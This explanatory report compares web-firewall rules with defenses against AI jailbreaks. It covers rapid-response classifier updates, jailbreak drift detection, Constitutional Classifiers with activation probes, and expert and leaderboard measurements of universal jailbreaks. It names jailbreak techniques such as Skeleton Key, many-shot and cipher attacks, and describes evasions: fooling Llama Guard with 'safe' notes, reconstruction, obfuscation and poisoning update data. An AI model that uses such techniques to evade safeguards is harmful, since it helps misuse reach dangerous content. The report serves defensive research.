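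Exceptions can stay in place after the problem that prompted them is fixed. Once a customer changes the action of one of Cloudflare's rules, the company can no longer override that setting. Suppose a site owner switches a rule to log-only after it blocks some orders, and Cloudflare corrects the rule a week later. The rule will still block nothing on that site until the owner switches it back.

A rule can also stop working when something it refers to changes. Cloudflare sells a product that checks prompts sent to its customers' AI applications and sorts unsafe ones by topic. When the company revised the topic list in October 2026, customers' rules stayed valid, but any rule that used a removed or renamed topic stopped matching prompts on that topic. Cloudflare asked customers to review their rules, but anyone who missed the notice might not have realized that prompts they meant to block were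 getting through.

Software might take over some of the tuning. In September 2026, Cloudflare announced Application Profiles, which learns from a site's traffic what valid requests look like, including each field's usual length and characters. This could make allowlists practical for large sites, where OWASP considers them too much work to write by hand. The product only labels unusual requests until the customer decides to block them, so somebody still has to judge which are harmless.

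### Flaws in the filter itself

A WAF handles hostile input, and it can have vulnerabilities of its own. In 2025, FortiWeb, a WAF made by the security company Fortinet, had a flaw (CVE-2025-64446) that let an outsider send a manipulated header to reach its administrative functions without logging in. Cloudflare's *Changelog* warns that an intruder could tamper with the configuration, which on a WAF might mean switching off the rules. Cloudflare added a rule to its own WAF to block the attack, which served as a virtual patch for FortiWeb.

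In October 2026, Cloudflare released a rule for a memory flaw in F5's BIG-IP, the product family that includes F5's Advanced WAF. Attackers could use the flaw to run their own code on the device. Organizations that run their own WAF therefore have to install code fixes for it as well, and those fixes can be delayed for the same reasons as any others. Slow rules are another weakness. In 2019, one slow rule overloaded Cloudflare's servers under ordinary traffic, and an attacker who discovered such a rule could choose text that made it even slower.

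### When to retire a rule

In OWASP's follow-up phase, the team checks whether a code fix has made a rule unnecessary. It also reports regularly on which virtual patches have matched requests, mainly to show the rules' value.

Checking whether any copy of the vulnerable program is still running is a safer way for the team to decide which rules to delete than relying on these reports. A rule that hasn't matched anything for a year may still be the only protection for a forgotten server, and a rule that matches every day may be blocking scanners that look for a flaw the site no longer has.

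A rule that describes a general attack pattern may be worth keeping even after the last unpatched copy of the software is gone. A customer who switched off the December 2025 React rule after installing the code fix would have lost some protection against the flaw disclosed in May. There is much less reason to keep a rule that matches only one exploit, because it still uses processor time and can block legitimate requests when the site changes.

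Cloudflare does retire rules, normally with at least seven days' notice. In August 2026 it disabled a rule against disguised commands because the detection method was outdated. But it has to be more cautious than the owner of a single site, who can check which software is installed. Cloudflare can't easily do that for every site on its network, so it may have to keep a rule long after most of its customers have installed the fix.

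## Two experiments in updating a jailbreak classifier

An engineer can write a WAF rule from a single exploit, but a jailbreak classifier needs training examples, and few exist when a jailbreak is new. In November 2024, Peng and colleagues tested whether a handful of examples would be enough. A few months later, in *JailbreaksOverTime*, Piet, Chow and colleagues (2025) measured how quickly a classifier goes out of date and whether regularly retraining it on its own labels can prevent this.

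Attackers had publicly broken one of the best methods for making models resist jailbreaks within hours of its release. Peng and colleagues therefore set aside the goal of a perfect defense and asked how well a developer could recover after an imperfect one failed.

### Six attack strategies and a few examples

Their benchmark, RapidResponseBench, simulates a developer who has noticed a few successful attacks. The researchers placed Llama Guard 2, a safety classifier made by Meta, in front of three language models: GPT-4o, Llama 3 8B and Mistral 7B. The classifier read only the user's prompt. They then attacked each combination with six published strategies:

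- PAIR has one language model rewrite a request until the target model complies.
- ReNeLLM hides the request inside another task, such as completing a table or a program.
- Skeleton Key tells the model to attach a warning to harmful answers instead of refusing.
- Many-shot jailbreaking fills the prompt with examples of a model giving harmful answers.
- Crescendo starts with innocent questions and approaches the forbidden topic over several turns.
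- Cipher writes the request in code.

The researchers gave the defense between one and 25 successful examples of each strategy, then measured the attack success rate on two sets of new attacks. One set used the same strategies to make different harmful requests, and the other used altered versions of the strategies. For example, the known cipher attacks used a letter-shifting code or numeric character codes, and the variants used Morse code. The PAIR variants added misspellings, translated words and random characters.

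The many-shot attack failed at first because the classifier detected the harmful text in the examples. The researchers got past it by adding a note to each message claiming that the message was safe. Llama Guard 2 is itself a language model, so the text it is supposed to judge can also influence it as an instruction. A ModSecurity rule doesn't have this weakness. Like WAFs, though, Llama Guard 2 could read only a limited amount of input, about 8,000 tokens at a time. The researchers cut the middle out of longer prompts, so an attacker might be able to use padding much as Mayer did against Cloudflare.

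### Proliferation

A classifier trained on a single jailbreak could easily learn to detect the wrong feature. If the example asks for help with identity theft inside a film script, the classifier might learn to block questions about identity theft and miss the same script when it involves another crime.

Peng and colleagues addressed this with a method they call jailbreak proliferation. They gave a language model one observed jailbreak and a different harmful request. The model summarized the jailbreak's technique, then wrote a new prompt applying it to the other request. They repeated this 1,000 times for each strategy, spreading the attempts evenly over many kinds of harm. The technique was then the main thing the examples shared, so the classifier was more likely to learn to recognize it.

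Proliferation is similar in part to OWASP's procedure for writing a rule, in which the rule writer varies an exploit to find out which of its elements are necessary. But the OWASP procedure produces a stated condition that the writer can check, while nobody can inspect a classifier trained through proliferation and see what it has learned to look for.

With one observed example per strategy and no proliferation, attacks on the fine-tuned classifier succeeded 12% of the time, averaged over both test sets. With 1,000 proliferation attempts per strategy, the rate fell to about 1.3%. For the test without proliferation, the researchers repeated the observed example until the training set was equally large, so the improvement came from the variety of examples and not from extra training.

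More capable models also wrote somewhat more useful variants. Using the strongest model instead of the weakest to write them lowered the attack success rate by about 40%, though the improvement was not steady from one model to the next.

Some of the variants were poor. For example, when the researchers asked the language model for a Skeleton Key prompt about making a bomb, it once wrote a request for help building an emergency warning device from household items. The training data labeled such prompts as attacks, which could teach the classifier to block harmless questions.

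### Regular expressions against a trained classifier

The researchers compared five ways of using the variants:

| Defense | How it works | Results on altered strategies |
|---|---|---|
| Guard fine-tuning | Trains the input classifier on the attacks and their variants | Best of the five |
| Regex | Has a language model write regular expressions that match them | Much worse than on known strategies |
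| Embedding | Turns each prompt into a list of numbers and trains a simple classifier on the lists | Much worse than on known strategies |
| Guard few-shot | Shows the input classifier the five most similar known attacks with each new prompt | Smaller decline than regex |
| Defense prompt | Adds a reminder to the user's prompt that should make the model refuse an attack | Sometimes better than on known strategies |

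The regex defense most closely resembles a set of WAF rules. Claude 3.5 Sonnet tried to write a pattern for every observed attack and every variant, with up to five attempts at each. It had to try again if the pattern failed to match the attack, matched a harmless prompt from a test collection or took too long to run. The time check guards against the kind of backtracking that overloaded Cloudflare's servers in 2019. The finished system blocked a prompt if any pattern matched.

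After one example of each strategy, the patterns reduced the success of known strategies by a factor of more than 15, and fine-tuning the classifier reduced it by a factor of more than 240. Against altered strategies, the patterns lost much of their effect, but the fine-tuned classifier still reduced success by a factor of more than 15.

The patterns did worse because an expression that matches numeric character codes generally won't match Morse code, just as OWASP's example rule for the text "XSS Test" would miss almost any real attack. It is less clear why the classifier succeeded, but it may have learned that coded text in general is suspicious. That would stop the Morse attacks but might also block requests from someone learning Morse code.

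All five defenses increased refusals of harmless prompts from WildChat, a collection of real ChatGPT conversations. The fine-tuned classifier increased them least, but it had an advantage because its harmless training examples also came from WildChat. Meta had probably not used WildChat to train the original Llama Guard 2. Peng and colleagues acknowledge that part of the fine-tuned classifier's result may come from a better fit to WildChat. Its increase in refusals could be larger on another company's traffic.

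The average of 1.3% also hides the difference between known and altered strategies. If both began with similar success rates, a 240-fold reduction for known strategies and a 15-fold reduction for altered ones would leave altered strategies producing more than nine in ten of the remaining successes. An attacker who picked attacks at random from the test sets would still get through after about 77 attempts on average, compared with eight at a success rate of 12%. A real attacker would need fewer, because they would keep using any strategy that worked.

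### When a quick update is enough

The most important condition Peng and colleagues attach to their proposal is that the developer notices the jailbreak. In the benchmark, they assume that a later check finds the harmful answers, even if it is too slow or expensive to run before the user sees the answers. Bug bounties and monitoring can help, especially if most people who discover jailbreaks mean well and use techniques similar to those of attackers.

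The developer also has to release the update quickly, which requires established procedures for training, testing and deployment. The benchmark doesn't measure how long these steps take.

Finally, relying on updates requires that no single failure be catastrophic. The update comes after a successful attack, so at least one user has already received a harmful answer. This is tolerable if misuse requires a long series of exchanges, because the developer can step in before much harm is done, but not if one answer could lead directly to great harm. In those cases a developer needs protection against attacks nobody has seen before, which Anthropic's Constitutional Classifiers are meant to provide.

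The benchmark is also easier than real life because the researchers chose the altered strategies in advance, so the attacks didn't change in response to the updated classifier. A persistent attacker would test the new classifier, see what it blocked and revise the attack, as researchers did with Vercel's firewall. Peng and colleagues note that attackers who know how the updates work might design attacks around them. The 15-fold reduction therefore applies to moderately altered strategies chosen without seeing the updated classifier.

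### Ten months of jailbreaks

Even if no attacker studies a particular classifier, the jailbreaks in circulation change as people find new ones and old ones stop working on models. This gradual change in the inputs is called drift, and it makes the classifier's training data less and less representative of what it has to classify.

AI companies keep their users' conversations private, so Piet and colleagues, most of them at the University of California, Berkeley, assembled a substitute dataset. It covers February to December 2023 and contains 19,650 harmless prompts from WildChat and about 3,900 jailbreaks. About 900 of the jailbreaks come mostly from forums and prompt-sharing sites such as Reddit and Discord.

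The other 3,000 are simulated traffic. The researchers took 76 jailbreaks from JailbreakChat, a website where users voted on which ones worked, and drew ten for each day. Half the time they favored jailbreaks with many votes, as a beginner might, and half the time those that were gaining votes, as an experienced user might. They added a different harmful request to each. The harmless prompts are real traffic, but most of the attacks reconstruct what people probably sent.

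The researchers trained a detector on the first month of data, using labels checked by people, and ran it unchanged on the remaining nine months. Its false-negative rate, the share of jailbreaks it missed, rose from 0.2% to 5.5%. The detector worsened slowly, which suggested that preventing the decline would take little effort.

### A detector that labels its own training data

In self-training, the current detector labels each week's prompts as harmless or as jailbreaks, and nobody checks the labels. The researchers then add these prompts to all the earlier data and train a new detector for the following week. This can work if jailbreaks change slowly, because the current detector will still recognize a slightly altered version of a familiar jailbreak. Training on that version then helps the next detector recognize the one after it.

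For comparison, the researchers also retrained the detector every week with correct labels, as if people had checked every prompt. To keep the comparison fair, they fixed the false-positive rate and compared the share of jailbreaks each detector missed:

| Initial training data | False-positive rate | Never retrained | Retrained weekly on its own labels | Retrained weekly on human labels |
|---|---|---|---|---|
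| One month | 1% | 2.0% | 0.2% | 0.2% |
| One month | 0.3% | 3.1% | 0.2% | 0.2% |
| One month | 0.1% | 4.2% | 0.3% | 0.3% |
| One week | 1% | 2.0% | 2.5% | 0.2% |
| One week | 0.3% | 4.5% | 2.7% | 0.2% |

With a month of initial data, the detector's own labels worked as well as human ones. If the prompts were spread evenly over the ten months, people would have to label about 2,400 of them for the first month and could leave the other 21,000 to the detector. Piet and colleagues consider it infeasible to label everything in practice, and a commercial chatbot receives far more prompts than this.

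With only a week of initial data, self-training worked much less well. At a false-positive rate of 1%, the self-trained detector missed slightly more jailbreaks than one that was never retrained, presumably because it was trained on its own early mistakes. At a false-positive rate of 0.3%, weekly self-training still helped, but self-training every two months did not. Retraining on human labels kept the miss rate at or below 0.4% in all these tests.

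Other attempts to save money also had drawbacks. When the researchers kept a month of initial data but retrained only on the half of the prompts that the detector classified with the least confidence, it missed 2.2% of jailbreaks at a 1% false-positive rate, no better than without retraining. Self-training reduced the miss rate of TinyLlama, a smaller model, only from 6.5% to 5.4%, although human labels reduced it to 0.3%.

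Self-training might also do worse on ordinary traffic, where jailbreaks are much rarer than the roughly 17% in this dataset. Before the researchers cleaned the WildChat data, they found 54 jailbreaks among roughly 19,700 prompts, or 0.3%. At a false-positive rate of 0.1%, the harmless prompts would produce about 20 false alarms. That many wrong labels would hardly matter among 3,900 real jailbreaks, but with only 54 they would make up more than a quarter of the prompts labeled as jailbreaks, and the next detector would be trained on them. The estimate is rough, since the researchers examined only prompts that had led to a harmful-looking answer and probably missed other attempts. Still, a developer would be wise to have people check at least the prompts labeled as jailbreaks, which would be a small fraction of the total.

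### Jailbreaks with no familiar features

Self-training depends on each new jailbreak resembling an earlier one. The dataset contained only jailbreaks written by people, so to test the self-trained detector on a different kind, Piet and colleagues used two automated methods, GCG and AutoDAN, which search for text that makes a model comply. The detector caught 14% of the GCG attacks that produced harmful answers and 10% of the AutoDAN attacks that did.

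The researchers therefore built a separate monitor, which looks at what a prompt does to a model instead of how it is worded:

1. It selects prompts that led to a harmful answer.
2. A language model separates the harmful request from the surrounding text, which may be a jailbreak.
3. The monitor combines that text with ten other harmful requests, each on a different subject, and sends them to a test model.
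4. If the answers contain at least five different kinds of harm, the monitor reports a jailbreak.

The monitor caught 79% of successful GCG attacks and 51% of successful AutoDAN attacks. It was less accurate than the self-trained detector on the main dataset, where the monitor missed 4.1% of successful jailbreaks at a false-positive rate of 1%. It also acts only after the model has answered, so in this form it can't protect the first target.

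The monitor is probably best used as an alarm. It could report new jailbreaks that had got past the detector, much as Vercel's runtime mitigation did for its firewall, and proliferation could turn the first few into training data. But it would miss jailbreaks tailored to a single request, because they don't work when the request changes.

### Updates in a commercial product

Neither experiment updated a classifier that was protecting real customers. *Yesterday's Shield, Today's Spear* (Ming, Chen and colleagues, 2026), however, describes a system that Sangfor, a Chinese security company, has used since April 2026 to update the classifier it sells to businesses.

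Sangfor's staff first confirm a new threat and collect at least 30 examples, which takes about two hours. Language models then write and check about 4,000 training examples, half harmful and half harmless, and the system trains a new classifier. A typical update takes 16 hours, or 24 if the classifier needs another round of training. The company's previous method, in which people labeled the data, took 40 to 90 hours. In two months the system dealt with 14 of 15 new threats without further help. The exception was an attack in a language for which the models wrote poor training data.

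These figures count from when staff start preparing the examples, so, like Vercel's response times, they exclude the time the attack went unnoticed. The results also come from Sangfor itself, although the researchers have published their test sets.

One of the threats was a form of role-play, and the old classifier blocked too many harmless prompts that used it. It caught 97% of the harmful role-play prompts but also blocked 67% of the harmless ones. The updated classifier blocked only 1.7% of the harmless prompts and still caught 98% of the harmful ones. The harmless half of the training data made this possible, because it taught the classifier not to block a prompt for role-play alone.

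### Forgetting earlier attacks

Adding a WAF rule normally leaves the old rules unchanged, but a classifier update changes the same numbers that encode everything the classifier learned before. Training on a new attack can therefore make the classifier worse at recognizing old ones. Machine-learning researchers call this catastrophic forgetting.

Yang, Fu and colleagues (2025), in *AdaptiveGuard*, measured the effect on a small classifier that they updated with one new jailbreak prompt at a time. It needed a median of only two updates to reach its best performance against a new type of attack. But when each update could change the whole classifier, its score on ordinary safe and unsafe prompts was 80%. When the updates changed only a small set of added parameters, it was 85%. (The score, called F1, falls both when a classifier misses harmful prompts and when it blocks harmless ones.)

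Yang and colleagues also updated one classifier on ten types of attack in sequence. Right after each update, they tested it on that type of attack, and it blocked every test example. This doesn't show whether the classifier still recognized the first type after learning the tenth.

Ming and colleagues did check this. For every update, they train a fresh classifier on the new examples and those kept from all earlier threats. They release it only if its F1 score is at least 95% on the new threat and has fallen by no more than five points on any earlier one. If it misses either target, they can still release it if further training corrects the problem. Retesting on earlier threats is similar to Vercel's practice of turning every bypass into an automated test. After six updates, scores on five of six general safety tests had risen and the other had fallen by a quarter of a point. But the training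 data keeps growing, so Ming and colleagues keep only 50% to 70% of each new batch.

Forgetting therefore seems manageable for a company that keeps its old data and tests against old attacks, but noticing new threats may be harder. *AdaptiveGuard* updates itself when a prompt looks unusual. When Ming and colleagues tested it on two kinds of misinformation written in ordinary language, it detected nothing unusual and never updated.

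### Attackers who adapt

Later research gives less support to the low attack success rates in both experiments, because neither included attackers who adapted to the filter. Piet and colleagues explicitly assumed that attackers didn't know about the detector or try to evade it.

*The Attacker Moves Second* (2025) shows how much this assumption can matter. Human attackers and automated methods that adapted to each defense fully or substantially broke 12 well-known defenses against jailbreaks and related attacks. The paper argues that a test is convincing only if the attacker knows the defense and can use resources freely to defeat it. *Self-Evolving Defense* (2026) reports a similar gap for filters that stay the same during an attack. A guard that stopped nearly every attack in a fixed set failed in about one episode in three once the attacker could revise its prompts after each failure.

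Updates shorten the time an attacker has to learn a classifier's weaknesses, but they can leave old weaknesses in place. In *Jailbreak Defense in a Narrow Domain*, Wang, Hughes and colleagues (2024) tried to stop a model from helping with one forbidden task, making bombs. They invited the public to attack their classifier and used the six successful attempts, out of more than 3,000, to improve it. The improved classifier outperformed the existing ones in most tests, but it still failed consistently against one jailbreak from a collection of 321 that other researchers had already published.

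The results of RapidResponseBench and *JailbreaksOverTime* therefore apply best to known techniques and modest variations on them. They are still useful because many people copy jailbreaks from websites and never develop their own. The tests provide much less evidence about skilled attackers with time to experiment, and they used models and jailbreaks from 2023 and 2024.

Attackers can also target the update process. Huang, Chang and colleagues (2026), in *Rapid Poison*, found that attackers who get specially prepared jailbreaks into the training data can make the updated classifier block harmless requests or miss harmful ones. They report that Anthropic uses the rapid-response method in its own safeguards, so the risk is not limited to benchmarks. A WAF vendor that writes its rules by hand is less vulnerable because an engineer reads the exploit before writing the rule. Sangfor keeps a person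 in its process partly for this reason, and accepts that each threat takes two hours of work.

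## Constitutional Classifiers and the effort needed to bypass them

Rapid response needs at least one observed jailbreak. Anthropic designed its Constitutional Classifiers to block attacks that nobody has reported yet, so its researchers started with a written description of forbidden content instead of a collection of attacks. They published the first generation in January 2025 and, a year later, a successor that needs much less compute.

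### From written rules to training data

In an example constitution from Sharma and colleagues, the list of harmful topics includes acquiring and purifying restricted chemicals, while the harmless list includes common medications and high-school chemistry. The researchers turned such lists into training data in four steps:

1. A language model without safety training wrote questions on every topic, then harmful and harmless answers to them. Another model removed any accidental refusals.
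2. The researchers varied these examples automatically, for instance by translating them, paraphrasing them or rewriting them in the style of known jailbreaks.
3. A language model received descriptions of known jailbreak techniques and generated new attacks, which the researchers added to the data.
4. They also added harmless text from outside contractors, so that the classifiers would learn not to block ordinary questions.

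A developer can cover a new danger by adding a line to the constitution and repeating the process. They can cover a new jailbreak technique by adding it to the variations in step 2 or the descriptions in step 3. Both updates can be made without collecting examples by hand or retraining the main model. Sharma and colleagues say this let them adapt the classifiers quickly when they noticed weaknesses during development.

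In OWASP's terms, a constitution is closer to a rule that describes the flaw than to one that describes an exploit. It specifies what an answer must not contain, however the attacker asks for it. But the classifier learns only an approximation of the written rules, so it can still miss prohibited content that is disguised in an unfamiliar way.

The researchers also trained the input classifier to block prompts that try to set up a private code for the answer. The output classifier has to score an unfinished answer, because chatbots usually display the text as it is generated. Its score at each token estimates the probability that the complete answer will be harmful. A single high score is enough to cut off an answer, even a harmless one, so the researchers gradually gave more weight during training to the highest score so far.

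### A robust prototype and a practical version

The best-known results from Sharma and colleagues come from tests of two different systems. Human attackers faced the prototype that refused about 44% of Claude.ai traffic. About 183 of the 405 people invited took an active part. They tried to use one jailbreak to make Claude 3.5 Sonnet answer ten questions about chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons, for a reward of up to $15,000. The researchers estimated from usage logs that the participants spent more than 3,000 hours on the task, with a central estimate of 4,720.

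None of the 113 reports contained answers to all ten questions in even half the detail that a model without safeguards would provide. Nine contained answers to more than six questions at that standard. No report contained fully detailed answers to more than five.

The best attackers mostly exploited the scoring. They reworded questions to look harmless, or obtained very long answers that happened to include enough of the expected terms. One report appeared to contain answers to every question because a fault in the surrounding software sent users up to 128 more tokens after the classifier had flagged an answer.

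The researchers tested the practical version against automatically generated jailbreak prompts. According to Anthropic's announcement, 86% of the prompts succeeded against Claude without the classifiers, and 4.4% succeeded with them. The classifiers raised the refusal rate by 0.38 percentage points and the computation needed to run the model by 23.7%. When the researchers applied the same improvements to all four kinds of weapon, instead of chemical weapons alone, the false-positive rate on Claude.ai traffic was about 1.74%.

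The researchers had earlier found that a model trained to refuse gave harmful answers to only about 14% of the human attackers' prompts. The 86% is higher largely because they had discarded generated prompts that failed even against a model without safety training, whereas the human attackers' prompts included many that would have failed against any model. The automated test also accepted less detailed answers. An attack success rate therefore depends as much on the particular collection of attacks as on the defense.

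### The public challenge of February 2025

From February 3 to 10, 2025, Anthropic let anyone try to get past its classifiers and obtain answers to eight questions about chemical weapons. The 339 participants held more than 300,000 chats and spent about 3,700 hours. Nobody got answers to all eight questions in the first five days. Four participants or teams did so on the last two, and one of them used what Anthropic judged to be a universal jailbreak. Another came close to a universal jailbreak, but had to feed the model parts of one answer. Anthropic paid the four winners a total of $55,000.

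Two features of the challenge made it easier than a real attack. An automated grader told participants whether an answer was detailed enough to count, whereas a real attacker would have to find out by following the instructions. Anthropic also left the classifiers unchanged all week. Anthropic said that in normal operation it could investigate users who repeatedly triggered the classifiers and update the classifiers if it found a weakness.

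Anthropic's challenge therefore tested a fixed filter, and participants could build on everything they had learned since the first day. Vercel's bounty also tested the people repairing the filter. Vercel kept changing its firewall, so a participant who needed several days to refine an attack might have found that the early steps no longer worked.

### Checking questions and answers together

Further testing revealed two weaknesses in the first generation of classifiers. In a reconstruction attack, as Cunningham and colleagues call it, the attacker splits a forbidden question into harmless-looking pieces and has the model put them together. Davidson and Mayer had used the same idea against Vercel's firewall. In an output obfuscation attack, the attacker has the model disguise its answer so that it looks harmless to anyone who hasn't seen the question.

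These disguises make the model's answers less accurate. Claude Opus 4 normally scored 74.2% on GPQA Diamond, a set of very difficult science questions, but it scored 49% and 32.3% under two of these attacks. The difference between the two attacks suggests that a better disguise could preserve more of the model's ability.

The exchange classifier, which judges the answer together with its question, makes both attacks harder. It checks the prompt first, then reads the answer in batches as the model writes it. Even a scattered question often becomes visible once the model begins to reassemble it. But the classifier used about 50% more computing power than the earlier pair, because a larger model had to read every answer.

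The researchers reduced the computation needed with a two-stage system. A smaller classifier screens all traffic and passes suspicious exchanges to a more accurate one, which determines whether to block them. A false alarm in the first stage uses some computing time but doesn't interrupt the user, so the first stage can be oversensitive. It passed on about 10% of traffic. The two-stage design, newer models and other efficiencies together reduced computation by a factor of 5.4 compared with the exchange classifier alone. The first stage accounted for about 77% of the remaining computation because it still had to process all traffic.

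### Using the model's own activations

For the final version, the researchers replaced the first-stage classifier with a linear probe, a very simple classifier that uses numbers the main model has already computed. As a language model processes each token, every layer produces a long list of numbers called activations. The probe multiplies each activation by a weight, adds up the results and converts the sum into a probability:

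p(harmful) = σ(w₁a₁ + w₂a₂ + … + wₙaₙ + b)

The a's are activations, the w's are weights, b is a constant, and σ is a function that turns any number into one between 0 and 1. Training the probe means finding the weights and the constant. For Google's Gemma 3 27B model, Cunningham and colleagues estimate that a probe would need about 377,000 operations per token. A small separate classifier would need about 8 billion, or 21,000 times as many.

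The training labels apply to whole exchanges, but the probe also has to score unfinished ones. If two conversations begin with the same innocent chemistry question and only one turns harmful, ordinary training would push the probe toward a score of 50% for the shared beginning. The researchers solved this by giving the most weight to the places where the probe's harm score is highest. They also averaged its scores over 16 tokens so that a single odd word would not block an answer.

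On about 7,000 exchanges from earlier human attacks, the probe let fewer attacks through than the small first-stage classifier and almost matched the larger second-stage one, but it flagged more harmless scientific questions. Combining the probe with the larger classifier worked better than using either alone, probably because they made different mistakes. The researchers chose the mixture that worked best on the same test data, which can exaggerate a result, but an equal mixture did almost as well.

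Probes may also reduce the AI version of a parsing discrepancy, in which a WAF decodes a request differently from the server behind it. According to the *Frontier AI Trends Report* from the UK AI Security Institute, a government body that tests advanced AI systems, an attacker could talk to a capable model in a language or code that a weaker monitoring model doesn't understand. A separate classifier then fails for the same reason as the WAF. A probe uses the main model's own activations, which may reflect the meaning of a coded question if the model has worked it out.

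Anthropic argues that attackers find it much harder to manipulate these internal states than the model's answers. The probe partly resembles Vercel's runtime mitigation, which also acted after the application had removed the disguise. But the runtime blocked an operation that every known version of the exploit needed, whereas a probe only estimates a probability and can be wrong.

### Results for the successor

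In the final system, the probe monitors every exchange and passes about 5.5% of them to the second-stage classifier. The system then combines the two scores, giving the probe's score 55% of the weight. Anthropic estimates that this adds about 1% to the cost of running Claude Opus 4, compared with 23.7% for the first generation.

Cunningham and colleagues asked human attackers to test the final system and three earlier designs. They counted an attack as a high-risk vulnerability if it answered more than five of eight questions in at least half the detail of a model without safeguards:

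| System | Computing cost (separate classifiers = 100) | Attack attempts | High-risk vulnerabilities | Share of real traffic refused |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Separate input and output classifiers | 100 | 695,000 | 13 | 0.073% |
| Exchange classifier | 150 | 226,000 | 2 | 0.038% |
| Two-stage system | 27.8 | 569,000 | 5 | 0.036% |
| Final system with probe | 3.5 | 198,000 | 1 | 0.050% |

The attackers spent an estimated 1,736 hours on the final system. They needed 30 hours to find the one high-risk vulnerability and found no universal jailbreak.

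The reduction in computation is large and easy to verify, but the improvement in robustness is less certain because the researchers found so few vulnerabilities. At the rate for separate classifiers, 198,000 attempts would produce between three and four high-risk vulnerabilities on average. If discoveries were independent, chance alone would produce one or none about 12% of the time. The systems also guarded different Claude models, and the researchers changed the questions and rewards partway through. The results suggest that the final system is at least as strong as its predecessors, but they can't establish the more than threefold improvement that the raw rates imply.

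Anthropic also says that refusals fell by 87%, from 0.38% to 0.05%. The 0.38% comes from the chemical-weapons version of early 2025. By the later tests, a system with separate classifiers covered all four kinds of weapon and refused only 0.073% of traffic. Most of the decline therefore came before the design changed, and the final system refused slightly more than the two-stage system.

Automated attacks have also succeeded against such defenses in Anthropic's two-stage system and, according to a February 2026 post by the UK AI Security Institute, in the best-defended systems generally.

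### Hours of expert work

The institute measures how long its experts need to find a universal jailbreak. The *Frontier AI Trends Report* compares two leading systems, released six months apart, that were both supposed to refuse help with biological weapons. An expert broke the earlier one in 10 minutes with a publicly known technique, while the later one took more than seven hours and required a new technique. The institute attributes such progress to extra layers of protection, including Constitutional Classifiers, but it has found a universal jailbreak for every system it has tested.

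Protection also varies by subject. In *State of Jailbreaks*, Davies (2025) reported that jailbreaks for biological misuse took his team at the institute about five hours, and those for other harmful content took 10 minutes. A classifier can't protect against requests its developer never trained it to recognize. Some subjects are also harder to cover because many harmless requests resemble the harmful ones.

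OpenAI's safeguards also work in two stages. The first checks whether a conversation concerns a sensitive subject such as biology, while Anthropic's first stage looks for jailbreak attempts, according to Cunningham and colleagues. When the institute tested the cybersecurity safeguards of OpenAI's GPT-5.5 in spring 2026, its experts needed six hours to develop a universal jailbreak, The Decoder reported. The jailbreak worked on every malicious request OpenAI had supplied, including multi-step tasks, according to Digital Watch's *GPT-5.5 ranks among strongest models in UK cyber evaluation*. OpenAI then updated the safeguards several times, but the institute could not verify how well the final version worked.

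The institute also found universal cybersecurity jailbreaks in every round of testing before GPT-5.6's release, some within hours, according to the security vendor Penligent, which cites OpenAI's safety documentation. OpenAI says it reproduces each reported jailbreak, changes the safeguards and tests them again, much as Vercel did. OpenAI also spent more than 700,000 hours of processor time searching for universal jailbreaks automatically, but that figure doesn't measure how much work an attacker would need to find one.

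The six- and seven-hour results come from tests on different subjects, so they don't show that all the best safeguards are about equally strong. The institute's hours also aren't comparable with Anthropic's. In the later tests, attackers found four universal jailbreaks for the separate classifiers, after an average of 27 hours each. In the public challenge, one universal jailbreak took about 3,700 hours. The 27-hour average covers only successful searches, while the 3,700 hours include the time of everyone who failed. Experts who attack AI systems for a living also use techniques from earlier tests, and the hours they spent learning those techniques aren't counted.

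Even so, expert hours measure how much work it takes to find a new jailbreak, provided that the attackers are skilled and keep trying. A success rate doesn't measure this, because even if a filter blocks 99.9% of old jailbreaks, an attacker might find a new one that works in an afternoon.

### Counting universal jailbreaks

FAR.AI, a nonprofit that studies AI security, counts how many universal jailbreaks a standard search finds. For *Introducing the AI Security Leaderboard* (2026), its researchers combined more than 60 publicly known techniques into 1,000 random and 500 expert-guided attacks on each of four models. They called an attack universal if it worked on more than three-quarters of the harmful requests in one subject. The press release *FAR.AI Launches AI Security Leaderboard Revealing Hundredfold Gap* (2026) gives these results:

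| Model | Universal jailbreaks found | Estimated cost of finding one |
|---|---|---|
| Grok 4.5 (xAI) | 448 | about $58 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro (Google) | 249 | about $278 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol (OpenAI) | 0 | more than $14,200 |
| Claude Fable 5 (Anthropic) | 0 | more than $14,200 |

The number of jailbreaks found depends heavily on how people search. On Grok 4.5, random attacks produced 63 universal jailbreaks, while half as many expert-guided attacks produced 385. Many of these 448 jailbreaks may exploit the same weakness, so a developer might be able to stop dozens with one update.

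A model can have universal jailbreaks even if a test finds none. FAR.AI found none for GPT-5.6 Sol, but the UK institute had found them in every round before the GPT-5.6 release. These results can both be right, because OpenAI fixed the particular attacks the institute reported, and FAR.AI used known techniques while the institute's experts could invent their own. Likewise, the $14,200 is a minimum only for FAR.AI's search method, and a few hours of an expert's time would normally cost much less.

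FAR.AI presents its test as a minimum standard, and it works well as one. A model that fails can be broken by someone with $300 and a list of published techniques. A developer whose model passes still needs to know how long skilled attackers would take to break it.

### Why these rates can't be set beside WAF bypass rates

The WAF tests are hard to compare with each other because they counted different things, including requests, configurations and vulnerabilities. Jailbreak success rates are even harder to compare with them because the two fields define success differently. In Vercel's bounty, a bypass counted if the researcher retrieved a secret value from the server, which leaves little room for disagreement. In a jailbreak test, somebody has to judge how much dangerous detail an answer contains. When Sharma and colleagues raised the required detail from half to all of what an unguarded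 model provides, the number of reports that answered more than six questions fell from nine to zero, even though the attacks and classifiers were the same.

A WAF bypass rate measures only the filter, because a vulnerable application doesn't refuse an exploit that reaches it. A jailbreak success rate usually measures the classifiers and the main model together. In Anthropic's automated test, Claude without any classifier refused 14% of the jailbreak prompts. An exploit that gets past a WAF also has its full effect, while a question disguised to get past a classifier may get a less accurate answer.

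The harm from one successful bypass also differs. A single React2Shell request could give an attacker control of a server, whereas making a chemical weapon takes many steps, and a person without training would need reliable help with most of them. Suppose such a person needs detailed answers about ten steps and has a 60% chance of getting each one, the rate Sharma and colleagues took from their most successful attacker. If the chances were independent, the person would get all ten answers only about 0.6% of the time (0.6¹⁰ ≈ 0.006).

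A universal jailbreak removes that protection, because a technique that works for one step will probably work for the rest. This is why Anthropic and the UK institute concentrate on universal jailbreaks, and why a low success rate per attempt is not very reassuring if even one success is universal. WAF testers don't need to distinguish universal bypasses from narrower ones for a flaw like React2Shell, because the attacker needs to get through only once.

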